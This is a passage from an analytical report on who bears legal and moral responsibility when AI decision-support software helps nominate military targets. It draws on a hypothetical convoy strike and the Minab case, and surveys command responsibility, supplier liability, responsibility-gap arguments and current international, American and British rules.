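However, the mission attributed this awareness to "the U.S.", and a criminal court would have to find that a particular person had it. The strongest candidates would be the senior commanders who, according to CNN's sources, approved strikes despite alerts that the intelligence was out of date. It would be much harder to convict a reviewer who had seen only a database entry that gave no sign of uncertainty.

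The headline *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reflects the finding's limited legal force. The UN mission is not a court and cannot start a prosecution. But national courts or international tribunals can use its findings in their own investigations (*UN mission*, Times of Israel). The International Criminal Court is an unlikely venue because neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the Rome Statute, and the court's judges would probably require more than recklessness. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by a special declaration, but that could expose its own officials to prosecution, whom the mission accused of crimes against humanity during a crackdown on protesters.

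### Commanders and the crimes of subordinates

*Command responsibility* is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces its modern form to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had massacred civilians in the Philippines. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove that:

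- the commander had effective control over the forces involved;
- those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
- the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit it;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or to have the offenders punished;
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

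The commander in the convoy case clearly controlled the staff. But if everyone on the staff made an honest mistake, no subordinate committed a crime, so the charge fails at the next element. The words "should have known" refer to the crimes of subordinates, so they do not make a commander's own carelessness about a target a war crime.

The result would change if the analyst had recognised school buses in the video and passed the file anyway to meet a quota. That would be a crime, and a commander who had ignored earlier complaints about such conduct could be liable for it. The prosecutor might not have to name the analyst. Heller cites the 2006 judgment on the Bosnian commander Naser Orić, in which the trial judges held that it is enough to show that the offenders belonged to a group under the superior's control. Appeal judges acquitted Orić in 2008.

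Scharf and Bazzy want judges to fill the gap by treating targeting software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders have to train their subordinates, intervene to prevent violations and discipline offenders. For software, training would mean testing and updating it, and intervening would mean monitoring it and stopping it when necessary. Discipline would fall on the people behind the system. They would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of the parts they control. They prefer this to strict liability, which requires no fault and which they think would need a new treaty.

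The proposal addresses a weakness in present law, under which a commander who knows less about the software is safer from prosecution. But command responsibility holds a commander responsible for someone else's crime, and Scharf and Bazzy themselves accept that software has no agency or intent. A model that mislabels a convoy commits no crime, so the commander has not failed to prevent or punish one. Heller reports that nearly all scholars, whether they support or oppose autonomous weapons, agree that the doctrine does not cover a human commander's relationship to a machine.

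Judges who applied command responsibility to a targeting system would in effect be creating a new offence of negligently supervising it. Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Scharf and Bazzy could reply that command responsibility is a form of liability for a crime, not part of its definition, but an accused commander would still face punishment for conduct that no written rule had made criminal. A national legislature could create the offence openly and require commanders to test, monitor and stop the system.

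Treating developers as commanders is even harder. An engineer cannot call off the attack on the convoy or punish the officer who lowered the threshold. The engineer's managers control their employees, and civilian superiors can be liable for their employees' crimes. But under the Rome Statute, a civilian superior is liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, which is harder to prove than that they "should have known".

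A known error rate does not by itself satisfy the "should have known" standard. It gives the commander reason to expect mistakes, but honest mistakes are not crimes, however common they are. The error rate would matter if a court held that the targeting officer had committed a crime by recklessly lowering the threshold without arranging extra checks. The prosecutor could then argue that a competent commander would have read the test report, asked about the threshold and discovered what the officer was doing.

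Earlier wrongful attacks would be stronger evidence against a commander than a test report. Heller notes that a commander who has learned of one crime by subordinates will find it much harder to plead ignorance of the next. Commanders get few such warnings if their staff never investigate whom their strikes have killed, and Israeli forces reportedly dropped damage assessments for junior targets in Gaza. The Rome Statute's standard leaves less room for this kind of ignorance than the Yugoslavia tribunal's, which required that the commander already had some information pointing to crimes.

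### Companies and their engineers

The ICC can try only individuals, so it could charge the supplier's engineers or executives but not the company. Some national courts can also try companies. To convict a supplier of complicity, a court normally needs evidence that the supplier knew about the crime. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had sold Zyklon B to the SS, because it found he knew the SS was using the gas to kill people. The company in the convoy case, by contrast, sold software for finding military vehicles and disclosed how often it failed.

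Scharf and Bazzy look for a more flexible approach in the ICC's 2014 judgment against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. The court convicted him as an accessory for helping to supply fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro, without finding that he had carried out the crimes himself. Scharf and Bazzy argue that developers and commanders who knowingly contribute to a risky targeting system could be liable in the same way, with the software as a "digital co-perpetrator". But the Statute's rule on group crimes requires people who share a criminal purpose. The fighters at Bogoro intended to attack civilians, and Katanga knew it, whereas the staff that attacked the convoy wanted to hit a military target. The comparison would fit a supplier that kept improving a model after learning that its customer was using it to target civilians.

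*Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of negligence. Revised European Union rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 expressly include software. The convoy families would have to show that those rules governed their claim and prove that the model was defective. A model whose performance matches its test report may not be defective, especially if the customer has lowered the threshold. The families would have a better argument if the company had hidden the error rate or tested the model only in daylight.

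In the United States, a supplier can also use the *government contractor defence*. The Supreme Court set out its conditions in 1988 in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, after a Marine pilot drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch he could not open. A contractor escapes liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not. The test report would help the company meet the condition about warnings. The condition about specifications is harder to meet for machine learning, because the government may specify how well a model should perform without approving how it distinguishes a bus from an army lorry. The company might also have retrained the model since the government approved it.

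Suppliers have further protection when their systems are used in combat. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the companies that helped build the Aegis system on the Vincennes. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed their claims, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people a military attacks in combat, even when it attacks them by mistake. American courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends when a contractor departs from the military's instructions. A court that followed *Koohi* would probably dismiss a suit over the convoy without examining whether the model was defective.

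The contract between the supplier and the government settles which of them pays. It can make the government responsible for the data and the threshold, and American law allows the government to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. Such terms do not bind the families or protect anyone from a criminal charge, but they can affect a case by showing which checks each side had agreed to make. After Minab, Palantir said it was not responsible for identifying intelligence deficiencies. That statement could serve as a defence for the company and as evidence against any military staff who had left the checking to Maven. A contract that requires the supplier to give the commander its error figures would make it harder for the commander to claim ignorance.

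### The convoy, actor by actor

| Actor | Legal route | What must be proved | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | State responsibility | Its forces' conduct breached the law of war, for example the duty to verify | No court with jurisdiction, or immunity |
| Commander, for ordering the attack | War crime of attacking civilians | Intent to attack civilians and knowledge that they were civilians | Honest belief in the label |
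| Commander, as a superior | Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Honest mistakes by the staff and software are not crimes |
| Targeting officer | War crime, or a military offence such as neglect of duty | Conscious risk-taking where recklessness is enough; carelessness for the lesser offence | The ICC probably requires more than recklessness, and the officer did not order the attack |
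| Analyst | Military offence | Failure to carry out a required check | A three-minute review may have followed the procedure |
| Legal adviser | Complicity, or a military offence | Knowledge of a crime, or neglect of a duty to question the file | The advice was correct if the vehicles were military |
| Engineer or executive | Complicity | A crime by somebody else, and knowing help with it | No criminal purpose among the staff, and no knowledge of this attack |
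| Supplier company | Product liability | A defect that caused the deaths | Disclosed error rate, altered threshold, contractor and combat defences |

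## Who is morally responsible?

Even if no court could convict anyone over the attack on the convoy, some of the people involved may still deserve blame. Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame and trace both to Aristotle. The first is *control*, which means that the person could have acted differently and that the outcome depended on their choice. A driver who hits a cyclist during a sudden heart attack lacks control. The second is *knowledge*, which means that the person understood what they were doing, unlike a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the vial. *When Doctors and AI Interact*, a paper on medical software, combines the two into a single requirement that the outcome depended on the person's powers of thought and will.

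### Approving without knowing

The commander who approved the attack on the convoy had control in the sense that they could have refused. But they had no way to tell whether the convoy was carrying families or ammunition. The model, the threshold and the analyst's three-minute review had determined how the convoy was classified before the request arrived. Without better information, the commander could have been sure of sparing civilians only by refusing every request.

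Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it. The nurse would have no excuse if she had ignored a recall notice. The commander had not read the test report, but could have learned the model's error rate by asking the targeting officer. How much blame the commander deserves depends largely on whether a conscientious officer would have thought to ask. Commanders have always relied on other people's reports, but they have had a whole career to learn which people to trust, and they usually have much less practice judging when to trust a model.

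The Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender can less easily plead ignorance. The one who described himself as a stamp of approval knew that he was checking almost nothing. He didn't have time to find out much about each man, but he could have refused to sign, though refusing would probably have hurt his career. Pressure from superiors reduces such an officer's blame but doesn't remove it.

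### Can the commander carry all of it?

Many officers would say that whoever approves an attack is responsible for everything about it. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, defends a version of this view with an example from the US Navy. If a crew's negligence causes a collision with another ship while the captain is asleep, the Navy relieves the captain of command. In Filler's view, commanders who delegate a task to a subordinate or a program remain responsible for it. He considers trusting an algorithm without questioning it ethically the same as opening fire on an unverified report. He thinks commanders who cannot explain when a system is reliable have not earned the authority to delegate lethal tasks to it.

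This rule gives commanders a good reason to ask about error rates in advance. But the Navy can take away a captain's ship without thinking that she did anything wrong. Filler says that captains who lose their posts failed to build crews that could act responsibly without supervision, which is a fault of their own. If a captain had trained her crew well and a sailor fell asleep anyway, she would still have to account for the collision, but it would be unfair to blame her for it. Similarly, a commander who asked for the error rate, ordered a second look and still hit a civilian convoy must answer for the attack, but does not deserve the blame that a commander who asked nothing would.

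Filler's wider account allows for this difference. Following the political philosopher Michael Walzer, he holds that even justified killing leaves a *moral remainder*, a burden that a decent leader continues to feel. Someone can carry that burden without being guilty of anything. He also expects developers to answer for foreseeable flaws in their systems, and operators to answer for whether they use them in the right setting. He doesn't think commanders can escape moral responsibility by avoiding AI. In his view, a commander who chooses a cruder human method over a more precise but less proven system accepts civilian deaths that the system might have prevented.

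### The gap that Matthias described

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that it would be unfair to hold the manufacturer or operator of a learning machine responsible for what it does. We normally blame the manufacturer for a faulty machine and the operator for misusing one. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour, so neither can fully predict what it will do. Society could stop using such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

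*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* retells the best-known military example of the problem, which comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The programmers did not intend the attack, the commander could not have foreseen it, and it is hard to see what punishing the aircraft would achieve.

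If a risk is unjustified, knowing how often the harm occurs is enough for blame, so both arguments are wrong to assume that people cannot be to blame for what they could not predict. A drunk driver is to blame for running someone over even though he did not know who it would be, or whether it would happen at all. Likewise, the targeting officer can be to blame without having known that this particular convoy was civilian.

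A narrower gap in responsibility remains when nobody could reasonably have discovered the risk, or when people knew about it and were right to take it. An image model might pass thorough tests and then fail on a kind of lorry that had never appeared in the region. The LLM agents that Davidovic describes would widen the gap, because they may soon behave differently from the versions that engineers tested. The same kind of gap arises when an honest and usually reliable human informant makes a mistake.

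A case where no one is responsible is also different from one where the responsible person is hard to identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility becomes harder to trace as systems grow more complex, but good records, such as a log of who changed the convoy model's settings, can make it easier.

### Blaming those who authorise the system

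In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that startled the expert commentators. One of the judges thought Move 37, as it became known, was bad, but it probably won the game. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it.

Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, expects AI to bring the "unpredictable brilliance" of that move to military headquarters. Suppose a system recommends sending a tank into streets where doctrine calls for infantry. The plan is bad by accepted standards, so the commander cannot assess it on its merits and can rely only on the system's general record. The people who tested the system and approved it for use had the job of establishing that record. Simpson concludes that if the commander follows the official guidance and the plan fails,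 any blame falls mainly on those who authorised and regulate the system.

He then extends the argument to recommendations that any staff officer might have made. Once an army has authorised a system, commanders who follow it deserve neither blame for its failures nor praise for its successes. If their army knows that the system produces better results with less risk, they have a duty to follow it. Patients are free to prefer a doctor who can explain a treatment, even if their health suffers somewhat, because the risk is theirs. Simpson thinks commanders have no such freedom, because they are risking other people's lives.

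Simpson also imagines a ship's gun that has to hit 1,000 incoming drones within five seconds while an operator holds down a button. The operator is in the loop but has no time to judge any of the targets. Simpson says holding the operator liable would be exploitative, since it would let the military avoid responsibility as an institution.

The gun is a convincing example, but much decision support works differently. A commander often has more than five seconds and can check a finding such as "this is a barracks" against a recent photograph or a business listing. An explanation can also reveal a mistake before anyone dies, so it is more than a comfort that commanders may have to give up.

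Deferring to a program is more reasonable when it has a good record. *Diffused responsibility*, a paper on medical decision support, describes a doctor who disagrees with a program's recommendation but follows it because the program has always been right before. If the patient then suffers harm, it seems unfair to blame only the doctor. A targeting program's record is harder to check, because staff may never learn who was in a building, whereas doctors usually find out what happened to their patients. Simpson himself points out that an enemy adapts, so a program that did well in training may do worse in war.

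He therefore holds that commanders still have a duty to confirm that the system suits the situation. This duty matters most in the convoy case. If the army had approved the model only at a threshold of 90, nobody had authorised its use at 80, and neither the targeting officer nor the commander could say in their defence that they had followed the guidance.

Those who authorise a system must also ensure that it exposes civilians to less risk than a force without it would, and that the risk is as low as technology allows. Simpson first set this test for autonomous weapons and now applies the same account of blame to decision support. Without an up-to-date public comparison between Maven and human analysts, outsiders cannot tell whether the people who approved Maven could pass the test.

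### The people who fit the system in

Neither Filler nor Simpson gives much attention to the people who work between the developers and the users. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) call them *integrators*. They are the project managers, systems engineers, lawyers and interface specialists who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. They tell developers how a staff will use the system and make sure the staff understand its outputs. Müller and colleagues write about decisions to go to war, but a targeting staff needs integrators too. Hardly anyone notices integrators who do their job well. When something goes wrong, people usually blame "design faults" or "user error", as Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) observed in an earlier draft.

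One example is from 2025, when senior American officials discussed an imminent attack on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist. The encryption worked, but one official's phone had stored the wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion, and nobody had set up a way to check who was in the group. Good integrators would probably have spotted the danger.

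Integration problems also contributed substantially to the mistake at Minab. Connecting the analyst's digital tool to the main target database and warning the staff not to rely on Maven to flag outdated intelligence were both jobs for integrators. The public accounts do not identify who, if anyone, had either job.

Integrators often meet the knowledge condition better than anyone else, because they understand both the system's limits and how staff use it. But many have little control. Müller and colleagues point out that powerful users can overrule them or dismiss those who work as outside consultants, and that junior staff may keep quiet. An integrator who plainly warns a commander that many of the records are ten years old has done a large part of what morality requires. An integrator who says nothing to keep a contract shares the blame for what follows, and so does a commander who punishes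 people for giving such warnings.

In a decision to go to war, an integrator's mistakes may never be discovered. If leaders attack first because software classified troop movements as preparation for an invasion, nobody can find out whether the invasion would have happened.

*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper, states the principle behind such accounts, which is that responsibility belongs to those who delegate and design, not to the machine. People who share responsibility in this way are each fully responsible. If two people push a boulder onto a road, causing a crash, each is to blame for the whole crash. The targeting officer's fault therefore does not reduce the commander's. The danger is that when many people are responsible, each may assume that someone else has done the checking.

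### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Bode applies the idea to armed forces, arguing that people will probably continue to see the human in the loop as the main moral decision-maker, even when that person has little influence on the decision.

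Elish's idea is about who gets blamed, whether or not they deserve it. It is therefore compatible with the other views, and is a warning about how institutions might misuse them. If senior officers applied Filler's strict rule only to the people below them, the convoy analyst could end up with the moral blame as well as the criminal charge. Filler also warns that leaders may claim they knew too little to be held responsible, leaving accountability concentrated among the people below them.

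Four experiments suggest that observers tend to put more responsibility on the human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people about a two-member team that made a mistake while processing bank loans. One member was an employee, and the other was either an AI system or a second employee. Participants weren't told which member had caused the mistake. They rated the first employee's responsibility from 0 to 100, either as if they were that person or as observers.

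| Mistake | Whose responsibility | AI teammate | Human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (study 1) | One's own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsification and irresponsible lending (study 2) | Someone else's | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| Filing error (study 2) | Someone else's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Irresponsible lending (study 3) | One's own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | Someone else's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
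| Discrimination (study 4) | One's own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human received 7 to 14 points more when the teammate was an AI system. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to *perceived autonomy*: participants saw the AI as confined by its instructions and so assumed the person had more freedom to decide.

The mistakes in the study were imaginary and set in a bank, and the AI was a teammate, not an adviser whose work a person approved. The researchers also did not register their predictions in advance. But if military investigators react the same way, replacing an analyst with software would increase the blame on the approving officer, who might also know less about the target than before.

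### An intelligence officer in the software's place

Suppose an intelligence officer, not a model, had told the commander that the vehicles were a military convoy. The commander would still have relied on someone else's judgement, but could have questioned it. The officer might have said that she had recognised two army lorries, or admitted that she was guessing from the spacing of the vehicles. The model gave only a label and a score of 84. A current language model could answer questions at length, but its explanation may not match the process that produced the label.

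This difference matters morally because it affects what the commander can know, and better design could remove much of it. The screen could show the original images, their dates and how often the label had proved wrong in tests. Filler notes that software can record the information considered and the options rejected more objectively than a person can. He adds that such a record is only evidence and that somebody still has to answer for the decision.

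An officer can also refuse to endorse a target that she doubts, and because refusing could harm her career, her superiors have reason to take it seriously. Developers can reduce the number of doubtful nominations by making software withhold a label when its score is low, though a targeting officer can undo this by lowering the threshold. It is much harder to build a system that flags a kind of wrong its designers never considered.

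The commander's superiors and the victims' families can blame an officer who was careless or lied. Knowing this beforehand gives her a reason to be careful, and she can understand what she did and apologise for it. Engineers can correct a model, but no current design would make it answerable to the families. If an army requires an analyst to vouch for the model's output, the commander is again relying on a person.

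Having somebody to blame does not justify accepting many more mistakes, though. If a model mistook 2 civilian convoys in 100 for military ones and officers mistook 10, it would be perverse to prefer the officers because they can be blamed. Blame is partly meant to make people careful so that they make fewer mistakes, and the model would already make fewer. The families of any civilians killed would still deserve an answer, and the people who chose the model and decided how to use it could give one.

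The people who adopt a model also have more to answer for than someone who appoints a single officer. A flaw in the model can cause the same error in every file it processes, not just in the files one careless officer would handle.

### Feeling authorised

Filler is most worried that leaders will no longer feel that a killing was their own choice. He calls AI a potential "moral car wash". The decision passes through data processing, confidence scores and validation checks, and each participant sees only a small technical task. By the end, the leader feels that the system has authorised the attack. Filler cites the political theorist Toni Erskine, who says that treating an output as an authoritative decision is abdication, not delegation. He sees the same danger before a war, when a confident prediction of an enemy attack might convince leaders that they have no choice but to strike first.

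*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, provides the most direct evidence on this worry. In it, 36 cadets and officers played drone operators and decided in each scenario whether to attack a group of enemies. In some scenarios the right choice was clear, while in others attacking endangered civilians or infrastructure and holding back endangered allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds, and in half of the conditions an AI system gave a recommendation after they had reviewed the details. They then saw the result and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

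| Condition | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 |
| With AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds | 70.8 |

Participants felt less responsible when they had AI advice, but only by six points on a 200-point scale, and they still felt largely responsible. The researchers did not report any effect of the AI on how often participants attacked. The study had no human adviser for comparison, so a colleague's advice might have reduced participants' sense of responsibility just as much.

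Lower ratings under time pressure make some sense, because people with four seconds have less control and knowledge. The lower ratings with AI are harder to justify, because the advice came after participants had seen the details and took none of that information away.

Such ratings are also imperfect. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), the same team's report on an earlier experiment with 31 cadets, acknowledges that people may give the answer that makes them look good. The team therefore also asked participants to estimate the time between an action and its result, which seems shorter to people who feel that they caused the result. The report cites a 2012 flight simulation in which this sense of agency weakened as automation increased.

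AI lowered people's sense of responsibility in the Brussels study but raised it in the bank scenarios, perhaps because the studies made different comparisons. The Brussels study compared cadets deciding with AI to cadets deciding alone, whereas the bank study compared an AI teammate with a human one. People may feel most responsible when they decide alone, less so with an AI partner, and least with a human one. If so, people who used to decide alone would feel less responsible once software advises them, and people whose human adviser is replaced by software would feel more responsible.

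Feeling less responsible matters most if it changes what people do. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports an experiment in which participants decided how much money to give to another person and could involve an AI system in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less, and those who considered the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. Participants chose whether to involve the AI, so it may not have made anyone less generous. Some may have wanted to give less anyway and used the AI as an excuse, which is also part of Filler's worry.

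People can use a machine to avoid blame without giving it an improper order. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat*, the behavioural scientist Nils Köbis holds users responsible for a machine's unethical behaviour, especially when they have knowingly or subtly encouraged it. A commander who keeps demanding more targets and never asks how the staff find them gives the staff a strong reason to lower a threshold, even without ordering them to.

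Wording can hide the human choices behind an AI system's output. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes an experiment by Petersen and Almor on harm caused by medical AI. Some participants read that "Dr. AI advised" something, while others read that people had used an AI system to give the advice. The wording changed how participants assigned responsibility, particularly if they had little experience of such systems. Lo Bue and colleagues warn that presenting the AI as the one who acted may draw attention away from developers and organisations. Similarly, an official who tells reporters that "the system decided" leaves out the people who chose the system, set its threshold and accepted its output.

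### Blame before the attack, and duties without blame

In many apparent gaps in responsibility, somebody is to blame for an earlier decision. Simpson says it would be highly unprofessional for a military to use untested equipment on an operation. Filler holds the chain of command culpable if it authorises a system that nobody can reliably understand in the setting where it will operate. The commander in the convoy case may have had no reason for doubt on the night of the attack, but may still have been wrong to accept the model a month earlier without a briefing on its errors. An army that uses an untested model takes the same unjustified risk whether or not it kills civilians.

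Looking further back does not always reveal a culprit. Suppose a city is under missile attack, and the only system that can find the launchers in time has been tested for only two weeks. Using it might be the right decision, even though everyone involved knows that it will sometimes be wrong. If one of its errors then leads to an attack on a civilian lorry, perhaps nobody deserves blame.

The army would still owe the victims something. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would not blame him, but we would think badly of him if he drove on as though the death had nothing to do with him. An army has further reasons to respond, because it chose to impose a risk that the people in the lorry never agreed to, and it gained from faster targeting. It should therefore help the survivors, compensate the families and tell them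 what happened, including what the software reported and who checked it. Simpson's distinction supports this, since he thinks some person or institution is always responsible, even when nobody is blameworthy.

The families at Minab are owed such an explanation whatever the Pentagon's inquiry concludes about individual fault. Officials have already told reporters how the error arose, and the military could confirm or correct their account without having to decipher an opaque algorithm.

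Critics could object that if armies had a duty to repair harm but were not blamed for it, a rich army could pay compensation for each mistake that killed civilians and carry on as before. The United States made condolence payments after the attack on the Kunduz hospital without accepting that it had a duty to pay. But an army that owes repair also has to find out what went wrong and correct it. Once its officers know that a model misclassifies refugee columns as supply convoys, they have the knowledge and control that blame requires. If they keep using the model unchanged, they are to blame for the next such error.

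## What rules do states and suppliers apply now?

No treaty deals specifically with software that proposes targets, though the law of war applies to an attack regardless of how staff prepared it. Most of the newer rules on military AI either cover only weapons that attack without human approval, or cover all military AI but are too general for a reviewer to know what to check. Some suppliers have set their own limits, and the best known of these also concern autonomous weapons.

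### The treaty talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts or bans weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Villar quotes their latest working definition in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*. The definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Software that puts a compound on a target list falls outside it because an officer approves the attack, even if the officer does so after 20 seconds.

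The draft text in these talks calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over autonomous weapons. The phrase is a compromise between governments that ask for "appropriate" human involvement and those that ask for "meaningful" human control, which is usually a stricter demand. Villar explains that judgement means working out whether an attack would be lawful, while control means being able to intervene in time. "Context-appropriate" means that how much of each is required depends on the circumstances. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles on the open sea might need only limits on where and for how long it may fire, whereas a weapon that searches for vehicles in a town would need far more. Two governments can therefore accept the phrase and still disagree about almost any particular weapon.

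The phrase covers some judgements made before an attack, but only for autonomous weapons. Suppose a language model suggests attacking lorries of a certain shape on a certain road. If a drone picks out the lorries by itself, the draft requires human judgement and control over how the force uses the drone, including what kind of target it may attack. The draft does not apply if pilots bomb the same lorries one by one on the model's recommendation.

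Before the convention's Review Conference in November 2026, government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

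The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 of the convention's 128 member states pushed for binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

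The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. Such a ban would not restrict target nomination. It might encourage forces to add an approval button to a weapon that would otherwise be illegal, which would make the quality of human approval even more important.

### Talks on military AI in general

Other international initiatives cover decision support but create no legal duties. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", which affirms that humans remain responsible for military AI and its effects. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final document, while the United States and China declined.

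The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have joined it. The declaration comes closer to addressing the problem. Its definition of military AI includes decision-support systems, and under its terms states should train the people who use or approve such systems well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. But a state could meet those terms by giving analysts an hour's training, even if it then allowed them only two minutes to review each file.

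Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) criticises these initiatives for relying on abstract language about "responsibility", which can obscure the legal obligations states already have. The organisation prepared the briefing for informal exchanges on military AI between states and other groups, held in Geneva in June 2026 under a UN General Assembly resolution. The exchanges were not treaty negotiations.

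The briefing covers AI that helps to choose targets and assess civilian harm, but not autonomous weapons. It calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". Before lifting it, states would have to ensure, among other things, that the data are suitable, that users can mentally handle the pace and number of decisions, and that people can trace and explain the outputs.

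One of its main arguments is that armed forces adopt these systems before they know how the systems behave. Withdrawing a system after it fails does not help the people it has already harmed. Probabilistic software is hard to verify with formal methods, so engineers rely on simulations and trials, which show only part of how a system behaves. Human Rights Watch adds that data from one war may not reliably show how a system will perform in another.

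The moratorium would clearly cover target nomination, but its effect depends largely on what counts as the "basis" of a decision. A narrow reading would let a force keep its person-scoring system by saying that the analyst's confirmation was the basis. A broad reading might also stop an analyst from relying on software warning that a supposed barracks has become a school. Governments that reject binding rules even for autonomous weapons are also unlikely to give up software that most of their targeting staff use every day.

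### American rules

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before forces receive them.

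The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find, identify and rank possible targets before the operator chooses, so the directive's testing requirements cover some precursor judgements, but only when the software belongs to a weapon system. They would cover an image classifier built into a missile launcher, but apparently not the same classifier in Maven, which only informs people.

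The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply to all its uses of AI, in combat or outside it. They require systems to be reliable and traceable, among other things, but do not specify how reliable a system that nominates targets must be.

The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026 directly addresses the judgements made before a decision to use force, and would hand more of them to software. Its plans for AI agents extend to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth also ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. No American statute sets a minimum time for reviewing a target nomination or a maximum error rate for the software behind it, so a supplier that accepts the clause has little contractual basis for objecting to short reviews or high error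 rates.

Hegseth has said that humans make lethal decisions. DW reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied in February that the military wanted to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. These assurances concern the final approval, and they could be accurate even if software determined which thousand targets the humans saw and what they learned about each one.

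Congress has also paid more attention to weapons than to the software that nominates targets for them. The defence authorisation act passed in December 2024 requires regular reports, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which do not include software that only nominates targets. The congressional hearing of September 2026 did address the problem of human approval, and the House defence bill's clause on the Minab report would give lawmakers an account of one failure. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. How much this would reveal about targeting depends on what counts as an incident, and the reports would omit any wrong label that had not been discovered.

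### Britain and other states

Britain's five principles for military AI, published in 2022, apply to all defence uses of the technology. They can therefore govern a program that identifies buildings as well as a weapon that attacks them. For the compound, they would raise questions such as these:

| Principle | Question about the compound |
|---|---|
| Human-centricity | What could a wrong label do to the people who live there? |
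| Responsibility | Who answers for the classifier, its settings and the approval? |
| Understanding | Do the analyst and the officer know when the classifier tends to fail? |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Does it mistake labourers' housing for barracks unusually often? |
| Reliability | Has anyone tested it on buildings like these? |

A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, *JSP 936*, sets out how defence organisations should apply the principles and requires them to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. This gives Britain a clearer way to question a classifier that isn't part of a weapon than Directive 3000.09 does. But the principles let the ministry decide what is reliable enough, and outsiders cannot easily find out what it has decided.

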